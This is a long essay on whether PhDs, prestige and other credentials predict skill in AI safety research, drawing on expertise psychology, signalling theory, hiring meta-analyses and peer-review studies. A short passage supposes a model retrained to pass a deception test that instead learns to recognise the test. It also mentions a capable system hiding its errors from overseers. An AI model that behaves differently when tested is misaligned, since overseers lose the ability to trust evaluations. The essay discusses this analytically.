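Klein's fire commanders met both conditions. Burning buildings usually give some warning before they collapse, and the commanders had seen many fires. They typically thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and changed it only if they foresaw trouble. Kahneman's early job assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army did not meet the conditions. He felt sure that he could tell who would do well, and he still felt sure after results from the training school showed that his assessments barely predicted performance. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, so a funder learns little from how sure a researcher sounds.

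*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argued that psychologists disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different kinds of task. The review found expertise among astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and livestock judges. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, intelligence analysts, personnel selectors and college admissions officers performed poorly despite their experience. The last two findings should worry anyone who chooses research fellows by interview. Experts did better when outcomes were predictable, feedback was good and the thing they were judging stayed the same.

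Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors, for example, may judge unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. If they are right, an occupation is too broad a category for judging expertise, and "expert in AI safety" probably is too.

### What practice could teach in four safety tasks

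An evaluation is a set of tasks that a developer gives a model to find out what it can or will do. Many mistakes in running an evaluation show up within hours. If the scoring program marks correct answers wrong, or the model fails because a file was missing, anyone who reads a sample of the transcripts can see it. A trainee who runs fifty evaluations with an experienced colleague should get good at catching such mistakes fairly quickly. A wrong conclusion about how the model will behave in real use is more serious, but it may take months to discover, and some are never discovered.

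Feedback from evaluations can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. His hunches kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them. A developer who retrains a model until it passes a test for deception could make a similar mistake if the retraining teaches the model to recognize the test. Each passed test would then make the developer more confident in a method that doesn't work.

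Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. With current models, they can often test an explanation the same day. If they think one part of the network stores a certain fact, they can switch that part off and see whether the model loses that fact and nothing else. They can also practise on problems with a known answer, where one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another tries to find it. A PhD that includes hundreds of such experiments could teach real skill. Checking whether an explanation is complete is harder, because one that correctly predicts ten experiments may still miss a mechanism that operates only in rare circumstances. Some of the skill may also become outdated with the next generation of models.

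Developers test dangerous abilities in closed environments so that the model can't reach outside systems. People can learn to secure these environments well, because the same misconfiguration tends to leave the same opening. A security engineer can also hire attackers and find out within days how they got in. But if the attackers find no way in, the environment may be secure, or they may not have been good enough to break it. Training can teach people to find and fix known kinds of vulnerability, but it gives them much less basis for saying that no others remain. Practice against human attackers may even make an engineer overconfident about a model that can try thousands of routes at once.

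Predicting how a system more capable than its overseers will behave is much harder to practise. For decades, people have overseen programs that beat them at chess, but a chess program can't hide its moves and has nothing to gain by deceiving anyone. Overseers of a system with broader abilities might miss its errors or notice them only after serious harm, so feedback could be late, ambiguous or catastrophic. The system's behaviour may still follow regular patterns. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose heat shielding had unexpected damage. The fire obeyed ordinary physics, but the firefighters had never had a chance to learn how such a building would behave.

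Training in AI safety can teach the relevant theory, how weaker systems have failed, and the habit of checking arguments carefully, but it can't yet give anyone reliable intuition, whatever degree they hold. That supports Yudkowsky's doubt that accomplished people from other fields would do equally great work without quick feedback, though it also counts against trusting his own intuitions. If Christiano is right that we can learn about stronger systems from weaker ones, experiments on the weaker ones would provide some of the practice needed to develop that intuition.

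Kahneman and Klein's two conditions apply to intuition, but much research is deliberate reasoning. Astronomers can predict an eclipse that nobody has practised predicting because they have a theory that works. A PhD might similarly prepare someone for a new problem by teaching methods that don't depend on familiarity. This is a good reason not to read too much into the two conditions, but it applies only where there is a reliable theory, and nobody has a theory of advanced AI comparable to celestial mechanics.

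It can also be hard to tell who the experts are. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually ask people in a field who its experts are. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, instead require superior performance that the person can reproduce, and warn against relying on how someone reasons. Both methods may identify the same people in firefighting, where colleagues can see how far the fire spread. Researchers judging each other's predictions about superhuman AI can assess only the reasoning, so asking peers may measure little more than reputation.

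### Spence's model of a degree that teaches nothing

A degree could be useful to an employer even if it taught nothing. In *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), an employer can't see how productive applicants are before hiring them, but can see their education. In his main example, Spence assumes that education doesn't affect productivity. Getting an education still takes time, money and effort, but less overall for able people, perhaps because they find the exams easier.

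Here is a version with invented amounts, added up over a career:

| | Able applicants | Less able applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the employer, compared with a less able applicant | $150,000 | $0 |
| Cost of getting the degree | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Net gain from the degree if it raises pay by $150,000 | $50,000 | −$50,000 |

Suppose a degree teaches nothing, and able people are worth $150,000 more to an employer than less able people. Able people enrol if the degree raises their pay by more than $100,000, but less able people enrol only if it raises their pay by more than $200,000. Any pay gap between those amounts therefore attracts only able people. An employer who believes that graduates are able, and pays people what they are worth, will pay graduates $150,000 more. Only able people then enrol, which confirms the employer's belief and makes the correlation between degree and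 ability 1.

In Spence's model, less able workers have a productivity of 1 and able workers 2, and y units of education cost the less able y and the able y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to applicants with at least y\* units and 1 to everyone else. The less able stay out when 2 − y\* < 1, and the able enrol when 2 − y\*/2 > 1, so both conditions hold if y\* is between 1 and 2. Any requirement in that range sorts applicants perfectly, so raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 costs able people more and gives the employer no new information. A laboratory that began to demand postdoctoral experience on top of a PhD might likewise hire the same people a few years later.

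Sorting applicants by degree can leave everyone worse off. Suppose half the applicants in the table are able. Without degrees, the employer would pay everyone the average, which is $75,000 more than a less able person is worth. With degrees, able applicants would get only $50,000 more than that person is worth, after the cost of the degree, and less able applicants would get nothing extra. If only a quarter of applicants were able, the average would be just $37,500 above what a less able person is worth, so able applicants would be better off with the degree. Which case applies to AI safety depends on how rare the relevant ability is, and people in the field disagree about that.

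The degree stops predicting ability if it costs everyone the same. Suppose half the applicants are able, and generous stipends and easier exams reduce the cost to $50,000 for everyone. All of them enrol to get the extra $150,000. The employer soon finds that only half the graduates are able and cuts the extra pay to $75,000. That is still more than the degree costs, so people keep enrolling. An employer who believes that people without the degree are less able will keep requiring it, and so never find out that the belief is wrong.

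Spence also notes that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others. A machine-learning PhD is probably easier for people who are good at finding publishable problems and getting experiments to work, so it should be a decent signal of those abilities. It would signal an ability to foresee dangerous failures only if that ability also made the PhD easier. Someone who kept abandoning promising papers because of an awkward flaw might even find the PhD harder.

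In his model, employers correct mistaken beliefs about a degree by eventually learning how productive their staff are. But an AI safety employer may never learn whether someone's safeguards would hold on a much stronger system. Employers could therefore spend a long time overrating or underrating PhDs as evidence that someone can build such safeguards.

### Signalling and the human-capital view

According to the human-capital view, people with degrees do better because education made them more productive. Signalling theory also predicts that graduates will earn more and perform better, so comparing graduates with everyone else can't distinguish the two explanations.

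An admissions lottery would be more informative. A doctoral programme with more suitable applicants than places could choose among them at random, and years later have graders judge everyone's research without knowing who got in. The winners' research should be better on average if the degree teaches useful skills, but no better if it is only a signal, even though the winners might get better jobs. The losers would have spent those years on something else, such as engineering at an AI company, so the study would show what a PhD teaches compared with that alternative.

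Laws that keep weaker students in school longer provide another test. If schooling only builds skills, raising the leaving age from 15 to 16 should mainly affect people who would have left at 15. If schooling is a signal, some people who would have left at 16 should stay until 17 to distinguish themselves from the weaker students who now stay until 16. In 1986, the economists Kevin Lang and David Kropp studied American attendance laws and found that enrolment also rose at ages the laws did not directly affect. This is evidence of some signalling in schools, but it doesn't rule out learning, and we can infer little about doctorates from it.

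Critics of Spence's model can fairly ask why anyone would spend years on signalling when an employer could set a short work test. Spence accepted that how wasteful signalling is depends on the realistic alternatives. A work test is a realistic way to measure programming skill, but less so persistence. Spence also didn't claim that real education teaches nothing. A PhD in interpretability probably both teaches people and sorts them, because the experiments give good feedback and weaker students find the degree harder to complete. Practice can teach much less about predicting the behaviour of superhuman systems, so more of a PhD's value for that task would have to come from sorting.

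### How a layperson can compare rival experts

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's top prize, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that advanced AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. LeCun has dismissed such fears as badly exaggerated. A minister who can't assess the technical arguments has to decide which of them to believe, if any.

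In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks whether a layperson in this position can ever have good reason to trust one expert over another. He thinks so, and lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, their interests and biases, their track records, agreement from other experts, and assessments by people qualified to judge their expertise.

Laypeople usually can't check an expert's premises, but they may notice that one side answers every objection while the other repeatedly fails to. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence that the first side has greater expertise, but warns that a polished speaker can give the same impression. Bengio and LeCun debated the danger of AI before an audience in Toronto in 2023. A listener could have noted which arguments went unanswered, though a debater may skip a point because time is short.

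The minister could also count the other scientists on each side, but the count means little unless they formed their views at least partly independently. If X and Y both believe a claim, the evidence for it is

P(X believes it if true) / P(X believes it if false) × P(Y agrees with X if true) / P(Y agrees with X if false)

Suppose X believes a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 40% of the time. X is then twice as likely to believe a claim if it is true, so someone who started at 50% should move to about 67% on learning that X believes it. If Y is equally reliable and independent, Y's agreement raises the probability to 80%. But if Y is a loyal former student who agrees with X 90% of the time whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement is no further evidence and the probability stays at 67%. Goldman shows that any number of such followers would add nothing. Signatures on an open letter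 about AI are therefore hard to interpret, because many signatories trained together or read the same few authors.

Goldman groups credentials with expert agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and facts those experts consider fundamental. All three scientists have the same prize for related work, so it is no reason to trust one over the others. Hinton also won a Nobel Prize in 2024, but the committee awarded it for his past work on neural networks and had not examined his predictions about superhuman AI.

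Interests can distort an honest expert's judgement as well as tempt a dishonest one to lie. Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer drug studies in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. LeCun was a senior scientist at Meta, which develops AI, when he made many of his criticisms. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said that this let him speak freely. But people who warn about AI can also gain attention, and sometimes research funding, if others take the danger seriously. Interests probably matter here, though less than a clear record of who had been right.

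Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A layperson in 2000 couldn't calculate whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check. An expert who keeps making such predictions correctly probably knows something. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all backed neural networks when many colleagues had given up on them, and anyone can now see that they were right. That shows good judgement about which methods would work, which is different from knowing whether the resulting systems will stay under control. A layperson could check a prediction of catastrophe only when it was too late to act on it.

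Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing!*, argues that laypeople can't use any of Goldman's five sources properly without expertise of their own. They need to know the field to judge whether its members defer to one another too much, or whether a past success is relevant to the present question. In long-running disputes, they also find excellent credentials on both sides. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped the campaign to cast doubt on climate science. Levy accepts that people use the five sources, but thinks they mostly use them to extend existing trust to new people and claims.

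This objection is strong in the dispute between Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, which has continued partly because the obvious checks don't settle it. It is weaker for a grant officer comparing a competent researcher with a crank, since the crank may have no independent supporters and a long list of failed predictions. The minister doesn't have to decide who is right. If people with equally good credentials disagree about the risk of a catastrophe, it is reasonable to take the risk seriously and pay for precautions that would be worthwhile even if a catastrophe is fairly unlikely.

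### Fluency and the ability to contribute

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise that an interviewer could easily confuse. People with contributory expertise can do a field's work, while people with only interactional expertise can discuss it competently because they have spent enough time with its practitioners. In a test, Collins, who had studied gravitational-wave physicists for years without becoming one, answered questions about their field well enough that specialists generally couldn't tell his answers from a physicist's.

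People can easily find chances to acquire interactional expertise in AI safety because so much of the discussion takes place on public forums. After a year of reading and conversation, someone might explain the main arguments about deceptive AI very well and still be unable to design an experiment. A work test would reveal this, but an informal interview might not. Yudkowsky habitually judges researchers in conversation. He may be right that mathematics is hard to fake, but a good conversation about AI is weaker evidence that someone could do the research. A policy specialist or grant officer, though, may need interactional expertise more than the ability to train a model.

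Distinguishing people who contribute to a field from people who only talk well about it requires some way to recognize a contribution. Physicists can build a detector and see whether it works. In conceptual work on superhuman AI, researchers disagree about which results are progress, so they will also disagree about who is contributing. The distinction is much easier to apply in interpretability or security, where an outsider can ask for a successful experiment or a vulnerability that someone found and fixed.

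### Experts who judge outside their field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Nathan Ballantyne (2019) argues that we should doubt experts' judgement on questions outside their own field. He calls experts who judge such questions epistemic trespassers. His examples include Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who became notorious for his claims about vitamin C. An AI scientist who gives a probability of human extinction may be trespassing too, since the answer depends on politics, economics and military planning as well as machine learning.

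The economist Noah Smith objected in his Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* by asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This is especially hard to answer in AI safety, where a machine-learning professor and an alignment theorist might each consider the other an outsider, the theorist for never having trained a large model and the professor for not studying superhuman systems. Even established boundaries can mislead. Levy points out that calling a physicist a trespasser on climate science doesn't settle the matter, because climate science needs physicists.

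Some trespassers into another field bring skills that it needs. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think such skills can justify trespassing more often than most philosophers have recognized, but add that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer. A security engineer new to AI could meet that standard by testing a laboratory's defences and asking its researchers how the model was trained, but would fall short by declaring the model harmless based on the defences alone.

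Experts seem more likely to know their limits when they regularly find out about their mistakes through their ordinary work. Kahneman and Klein report that weather forecasters and engineers typically refuse to give judgments outside their competence, whereas financial analysts and psychotherapists get good feedback on some short-term tasks and then become overconfident about long-term ones. AI researchers could easily resemble the second group, since they learn within days whether a training method raised a score but may wait decades to learn whether they were right about superhuman AI.

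## Studies of degrees, prestige and performance outside AI safety

Most employers find out fairly soon how well their staff do the job, so psychologists have compared hiring methods with later performance since the early twentieth century. Other researchers have followed scientists from admission on into their careers, or tested whether reviewers judge a paper by its author. These studies measured supervisors' ratings, publications, career choices, contest wins and reviewers' verdicts, but none measured success at making AI safe.

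### Years of education and job performance

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarized 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing staff. It drew on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The studies usually measured performance by a supervisor's overall rating. Years of education had a correlation of 0.10 with performance, and only handwriting analysis and age predicted it less well. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered many of the other estimates.

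| Hiring method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Years of education | 0.10 | no new estimate |

In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions, usually based on an analysis of the job, and the interviewer scores each answer. An unstructured interview is closer to a conversation. In a work test for a repair job, applicants might fix a series of defective electric motors.

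Schmidt and Hunter also give a formula for what a hiring method is worth. Compared with hiring at random, the average gain per person hired is

validity × standard deviation of output × average score of the people hired

where the score is in standard deviations above the applicants' average. For managers and professionals, they put the standard deviation of output at 48% of the average. An employer who takes the top half of applicants on a bell-shaped score hires people about 0.8 standard deviations above the average. Choosing by years of education would therefore raise output by about 4% (0.10 × 48% × 0.8). On the revised estimates, a work test would raise it by about 13% and a structured interview by about 16%.

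The figure for education describes people who applied for the same job, and Schmidt and Hunter stress that education strongly affects which jobs people can get. In their example, applicants for a semi-skilled factory job have between 9 and 12 years of schooling, and those with 12 perform only slightly better than those with 9 or 10. This doesn't show how well surgeons would perform without medical school. The measure also counts years of education regardless of subject, so a doctorate in history counts as much as one in machine learning.

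Education predicted how well people learned in job training programmes (validity 0.20) better than it predicted how well they did the job (0.10). This might matter in a field where methods change quickly, though 0.20 is still low. Adding education to an ability test raised the validity for job performance only from 0.51 to 0.52. Even that gain depends on assuming that education and ability are unrelated among applicants, and Schmidt and Hunter thought there was probably some overlap.

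Many government employers score CVs by giving points for each year of experience, each year of relevant schooling and each course completed. This method had a validity of 0.11. Another method, which asks applicants to describe past achievements that show they can do the job and then grades them, had a validity of 0.45. That figure seems to strongly support judging people by what they have done, but it is much less certain than the table's other numbers, because Sackett and colleagues traced it to five studies in a 1979 technical report and could not find the report.

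They couldn't check the figure for education either, because it comes from a 1984 review that often reported little more than an average and never reported how much validity varied between studies. It is the best-known estimate of whether education predicts performance, but also one of the worst documented. A low value seems plausible because the points method gave a similar result, but I would not rely on the second decimal place.

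Other findings in this research show that training matters. Job knowledge tests, which measure what people have learned, are among the best predictors of performance. Schmidt and Hunter also cite evidence that performance rises steadily over about the first five years in a job and then levels off. The low figure for education suggests that years of study are a poor measure of what someone has learned.

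### Why the estimates fell

The estimates fell for several reasons. For work tests, a meta-analysis of 54 studies replaced an older narrative review. For experience, the earlier figure was based on time in the current job, while the new one is based on experience gained before hiring, which is what an employer sees on a CV. The estimate for ability tests fell mainly because of a dispute over the correction for range restriction.

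The old ability estimate began with an average observed correlation of 0.28. Supervisors often disagree about the same employee, so the analyst divided the correlation by the square root of 0.60, the ratings' reliability, and got 0.36. He then assumed that applicants' scores were 1.5 times as spread out as employees' scores, which raised the figure to 0.51.

Sackett and colleagues reject that last step. Most of the studies had tested people who already worked for the employer, and none of the employers had used the scores to hire. Hiring could therefore have narrowed the range of scores only indirectly, through something related to ability, such as an interview. If the hiring method has a correlation of r with the test, and hiring shrinks the spread on that method to a fraction u, the remaining spread in test scores is

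√(1 − r²(1 − u²))

If an employer hires the better half of applicants by interview, so that u is about 0.6, and interview and test scores correlate at 0.5, then applicants' test scores are only 1/√(1 − 0.25 × 0.64), or about 1.09, times as spread out as employees' scores. For that ratio to reach 1.5, nearly all the employers would have had to hire very selectively on something almost equivalent to the test. In a later set of 264 similar studies, the ratio was 1.06.

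The same mistake affected other methods. Analysts often calculated a large correction from the few studies that had followed applicants, then applied it to every study. A follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), reports that about 80% of studies in these meta-analyses tested existing staff. It also lists a newer estimate of only 0.23 for ability tests.

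Other psychologists think the revision went too far. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) argue in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* that the revision understates range restriction in studies of existing staff. Ones and Viswesvaran also defend correcting such studies in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*. Critics point out that missing data on applicants doesn't mean there was no restriction, and that older reviews found similar validities whether researchers had tested applicants or staff. They suggest estimating the spread among applicants from national data on job applicants, then reducing the estimate because people who apply for the same job tend to be more alike.

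Sackett's team replied in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023) that substantial range restriction is uncommon in these studies, so leaving out the correction does little harm. They accept in *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* that a correction is sound in principle when the necessary data exist. *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, by Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), has since argued for continuing to use the tests in hiring and admissions.

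The objection to the 1.5 figure is convincing, because employers can't have selected strongly on scores they never saw. Making no correction is a deliberately cautious choice, so the true value for ability tests may be somewhat above 0.31, but Sackett and colleagues calculate that even generous assumptions would raise it only to 0.36. The dispute hardly matters for deciding how much weight to give a degree, because education would still explain only about 2% of the variance in performance if a further correction raised its figure by half.

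The table's ranking is also less reliable than it looks, because different studies asked supervisors to rate different things. In separate meta-analyses, ability tests predicted performance better (0.51) than assessment centres (0.37), where applicants spend a day or more on exercises such as group discussions. When researchers compared the two methods on the same people, assessment centres predicted performance better (0.44, against 0.22 for ability tests).

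Validity also varies between employers. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but about one employer in ten could expect a validity below 0.18. The equivalent figure for work tests is 0.21, so an employer who wants to avoid a bad result might reasonably prefer a work test.

### Admissions scores and later research

Studies of scientists come closer to AI safety research. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) examined whether information on application forms predicts who becomes a physician-scientist. These programmes train people as both doctors and researchers, and usually take about eight years in the United States.

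The larger of their two datasets covered 4,659 graduates of 80 programmes who had finished all their training by 2015. It included college grades, scores on the medical school admission test (the MCAT), the time between college and the programme, age, sex and whether the graduate belonged to an under-represented group. The researchers trained a statistical model on 70% of the graduates and tested it on the other 30%. The model could not usefully predict who would finish within eight years, who would work somewhere suited to research, or who would spend at least half their time on research.

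The smaller dataset covered 593 students from the University of Pennsylvania and the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, of whom 523 graduated with both degrees and 70 withdrew. It also included the admissions committee's overall score for each student, based on the whole application and the interviews. Adding that score didn't help predict who would withdraw. The application data also didn't predict how many papers students published from their PhD or how prominent the journals were. Among the 255 students who had finished their later training, those publications didn't predict who went on to work somewhere suited to research.

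"Failed to predict" here means that a measure's AUC fell below 0.70, which Brass and colleagues treated as the minimum for acceptable prediction. The degree in the invented fellowship, with an AUC of 0.59, would have failed that test. In the national data, graduates in research-friendly workplaces differed on average from the others in MCAT scores and gap length, but the two groups overlapped too much for anyone to sort individuals by those measures. A measure can therefore fail the test and still be weakly related to the outcome.

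The outcomes are also fairly crude, and reflect who stays in research much more than who is good at it. Any job in a university or a drug company counted as a success, and about 80% of the national sample had such a job. Someone who left for private practice may have wanted a higher income or disliked writing grant applications, neither of which an admission test measures.

Everyone in the study had also been admitted, which could have hidden some of the scores' predictive value. Grades in the national sample still varied widely, from 2.09 to 4.00. Grades and test scores had a weak positive correlation of about 0.25, unlike the strong negative correlation among the medical students in Hamburg. This seems to count against compensatory selection, but pooling programmes could hide such selection, because some programmes admit students with higher grades and higher test scores than others. Pennsylvania's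 students, for example, had higher grades and test scores than Einstein's.

Most applicants now take a gap before the programme, usually to work in a laboratory. Brass and colleagues found that the length of the gap predicted neither completion nor a later research career. This result is probably most useful as a warning about confident selectors, because in an earlier survey over 70% of programme directors thought that taking a gap definitely or probably predicted whether a student would complete the programme.

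*Validity of the Medical College Admission Test for predicting MD–PhD student outcomes* similarly found that MCAT scores did not effectively predict students' publications, time to finish the PhD or first independent job. The study covered 40 years of MD-PhD students at one institution, Vanderbilt University, and again included only people who had been admitted.

Research on the GRE, a general test for American graduate schools, is more mixed. *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler and colleagues, 2017) followed 683 PhD students at Vanderbilt. GRE scores helped predict first-semester grades, but not who would finish the degree or how many first-author papers a student would publish. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) pooled results from many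 more students and fields, and found that the test predicted grades, faculty ratings and, less strongly, citations. Tests in the student's own subject tended to predict better than the general test, which fits the finding that job knowledge tests predict job performance well.

In *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017) studied PhD students at the University of North Carolina. Students who published several first-author papers had received stronger ratings from the people who wrote their recommendation letters. Test scores, grades, previous research experience and interview ratings were unrelated to first-author publications. Recommenders had usually watched the student do research, so a good letter may work somewhat like a long work test. A well-connected recommender may also help by placing the student in a productive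 laboratory.

### The department of training and the department of work

A famous university on a CV could mean that the person received better training, or that good departments choose good people. In *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of the current workplace. They studied 2,453 early-career computer scientists at all 205 departments in the United States and Canada that grant PhDs in the subject.

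The study matched researchers who had trained at similarly prestigious departments but worked at different ones, and researchers who worked at similar departments but had trained at different ones. Those at more prestigious workplaces went on to publish more than their matches. Training at a more prestigious department did not lead to more publications once the comparison accounted for where people worked. Both training and workplace made a difference to citations.

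A prestigious department can provide more graduate students, money and time for research. Someone hired there partly for a doctorate from a famous university will then publish more, which seems to confirm that the doctorate was a good sign. Matching can't rule out every difference between people, because a hiring committee may notice promise that doesn't appear in the data. Everyone in the sample had a faculty job, so the results don't compare people with and without PhDs.

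Good training can improve a scientist's work. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Fabian Waldinger studied mathematics PhD students in Germany, where the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome academics in 1933. Some departments lost many of their best mathematicians while others lost nobody, and students had little control over which happened to them, so the dismissals served as a natural experiment. Waldinger estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's professors raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of eventually becoming a full professor by 10 points.

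Waldinger's study is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of CVs, though students in the affected departments also faced other disruptions. It conflicts less with the computer science results than it seems to, because Waldinger included students who never became professors, while Way and colleagues studied only those who did. Good supervision might help people become competent researchers without making much difference among those who succeed. Waldinger compared better and worse doctoral training, so his study doesn't show whether a doctorate is better than five years of research in industry.

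### Outsiders in problem-solving contests

Credentials in the relevant field may be a disadvantage for some problems. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 scientific problems that companies posted on InnoCentive, a website offering prizes for solutions. More than 12,000 scientists took an interest, and the companies judged the entries without knowing who sent them. Solvers were more likely to win if the problem was further from their own field. Women also did better than men, which the researchers attributed partly to women's position outside the scientific establishment.

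A stuck chemist may benefit from a physicist's method that no chemist would think of. But the contests also favoured outsiders in ways that ordinary hiring doesn't. Companies had little reason to offer a prize for a problem their own specialists could easily solve, so the usual approaches had often already failed. An outsider would probably enter only with a promising idea, whereas a specialist might send in a routine attempt. The result therefore doesn't imply that a randomly chosen physicist would beat a randomly chosen chemist at chemistry.

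The winners were mostly trained scientists working outside their speciality, so the study supports looking beyond one field's credentials more than it supports ignoring credentials. The companies could also test proposed solutions in the laboratory. If they had been unable to, the judges might have preferred entries that resembled what they already knew.

### Famous names and blind review

Publications count as evidence of competence partly because other experts have reviewed them. If the author's credentials influence the reviewers, a publication record partly reflects those credentials and is not fully independent evidence of competence.

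Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, tested whether seeing authors' names and institutions affected reviewers' recommendations at WSDM 2017, a computer science conference. Four people reviewed each paper, and only two of them could see this information. Those who could had 1.63 times the odds of recommending a paper by a famous author, compared with those who could not. The odds were 1.58 times as high for papers from top universities and 2.10 times as high for papers from top companies.

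If a reviewer who can't see the names has a 30% chance of recommending a paper, an odds multiplier of 1.63 raises the chance to about 41%, and one of 2.10 raises it to about 47%. Either increase could easily decide a borderline case. An author's record might contain real information about whether to trust a result, so the experiment doesn't prove that the blind reviewers were right. But anyone who counts the publication and the famous employer as separate evidence is counting some of the same information twice.

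In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber, Sabiou Inoua and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the same finance paper, written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Inoua, a little-known research associate. About 23% of reviewers who saw only Smith's name recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's. The experiment used only one paper, and the difference in fame was extreme, so the effect is probably smaller for an ordinary professor and a student.

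Even a moderate bias can create a correlation between credentials and publications. Suppose a group of researchers at famous institutions and a group at unknown ones each submit 100 papers of equal quality, and a conference would accept 25 from each group if it hid the names. If seeing a famous institution multiplies the odds of acceptance by 1.58, the conference accepts 34 or 35 papers from the famous group. The correlation between institution and acceptance is then about 0.10, even though the two groups' papers are equally good. The successful authors may also get better jobs, where Way and colleagues' results suggest they will publish more.

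Hiding authors' names from reviewers reduces the problem, and the main machine-learning conferences do this. It doesn't remove the problem, because authors often post their papers online before the review is finished, and a reviewer may recognize the work.

### How often two committees agree

Chance affects publication records too. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about 43 of them. Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, so each rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. Random choices at the same acceptance rates would have produced about 64 disagreements, so the reviews were considerably better than chance but far from consistent.

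Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had run the experiment, followed the papers for seven years and reported the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, though higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying excellent ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the pattern fits Yudkowsky's complaint that ordinary credentials are least informative at the top.

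NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on about 23%. Beygelzimer and colleagues, who reported the results, estimated that a second round of reviewing would have changed about half the list of accepted papers. A single acceptance or rejection at NeurIPS is therefore fairly weak evidence about a researcher. A long record is more informative because luck tends to even out over many papers. Prestige bias doesn't even out in the same way, since it favours the same people each time.

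Random decisions weaken the correlation between credentials and publications, and prestige bias strengthens it. When a study finds a moderate correlation, researchers can't determine from the publication record alone how much each affected it.

### Using these results in AI safety

The hiring research applies best to research contributors and engineers. Their employers can set a work test that resembles the job, such as finding the fault in an evaluation, and can see within months whether the person does the job well. Work tests and structured interviews should predict performance in such jobs better than years of education do. But work tests suit people who already have the skills. A fellowship that teaches beginners may reject some fast learners if it tests only what they can do now, so grades or an ability test may be more useful there.

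The research is harder to apply to people who would lead work on controlling superhuman AI. Nobody has a sample of that work to use in a test, and a supervisor's rating would partly measure whether the supervisor agreed with the person's ideas. A structured interview could still make the comparison between candidates fairer, but its validity of 0.42 comes from jobs where supervisors knew much better what good work looked like.

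The figure of 0.10 for education is also a poor estimate of how much a PhD helps in AI safety research. It comes from years of schooling in mostly mid-level occupations, while a doctorate in a relevant subject includes years of research practice. Waldinger's results suggest that such practice can help when the supervision is good. The studies of admitted students mainly show that early test scores barely distinguish between people who have already passed demanding selection.

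The findings about workplaces probably apply fairly well to AI safety. A researcher at a large AI company has computing power, access to unreleased models and experienced colleagues, which an independent researcher may lack. If the two are equally able, the company's researcher will probably produce more. A funder who compares their publication lists without accounting for this would credit the company's researcher with some of the output that was due to the company's resources.

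Contests could let outsiders prove themselves on problems with a checkable answer, such as finding a behaviour that another team has hidden in a model. They would work less well for theories about future systems, which the judges couldn't test.

Prestige bias may be worse in AI safety than at conferences that hide authors' names, since much of the field's work first appears on public forums and company websites, where readers see who wrote it before they read the argument. Funders could reduce this bias when assessing proposals by having reviewers score each one without the name or CV, then revealing both and letting the reviewers revise their scores. If a score changed a lot, the funder could ask what the reviewer had learned from the CV that was relevant to the proposal.

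## Admission and outcome records from AI safety training programmes

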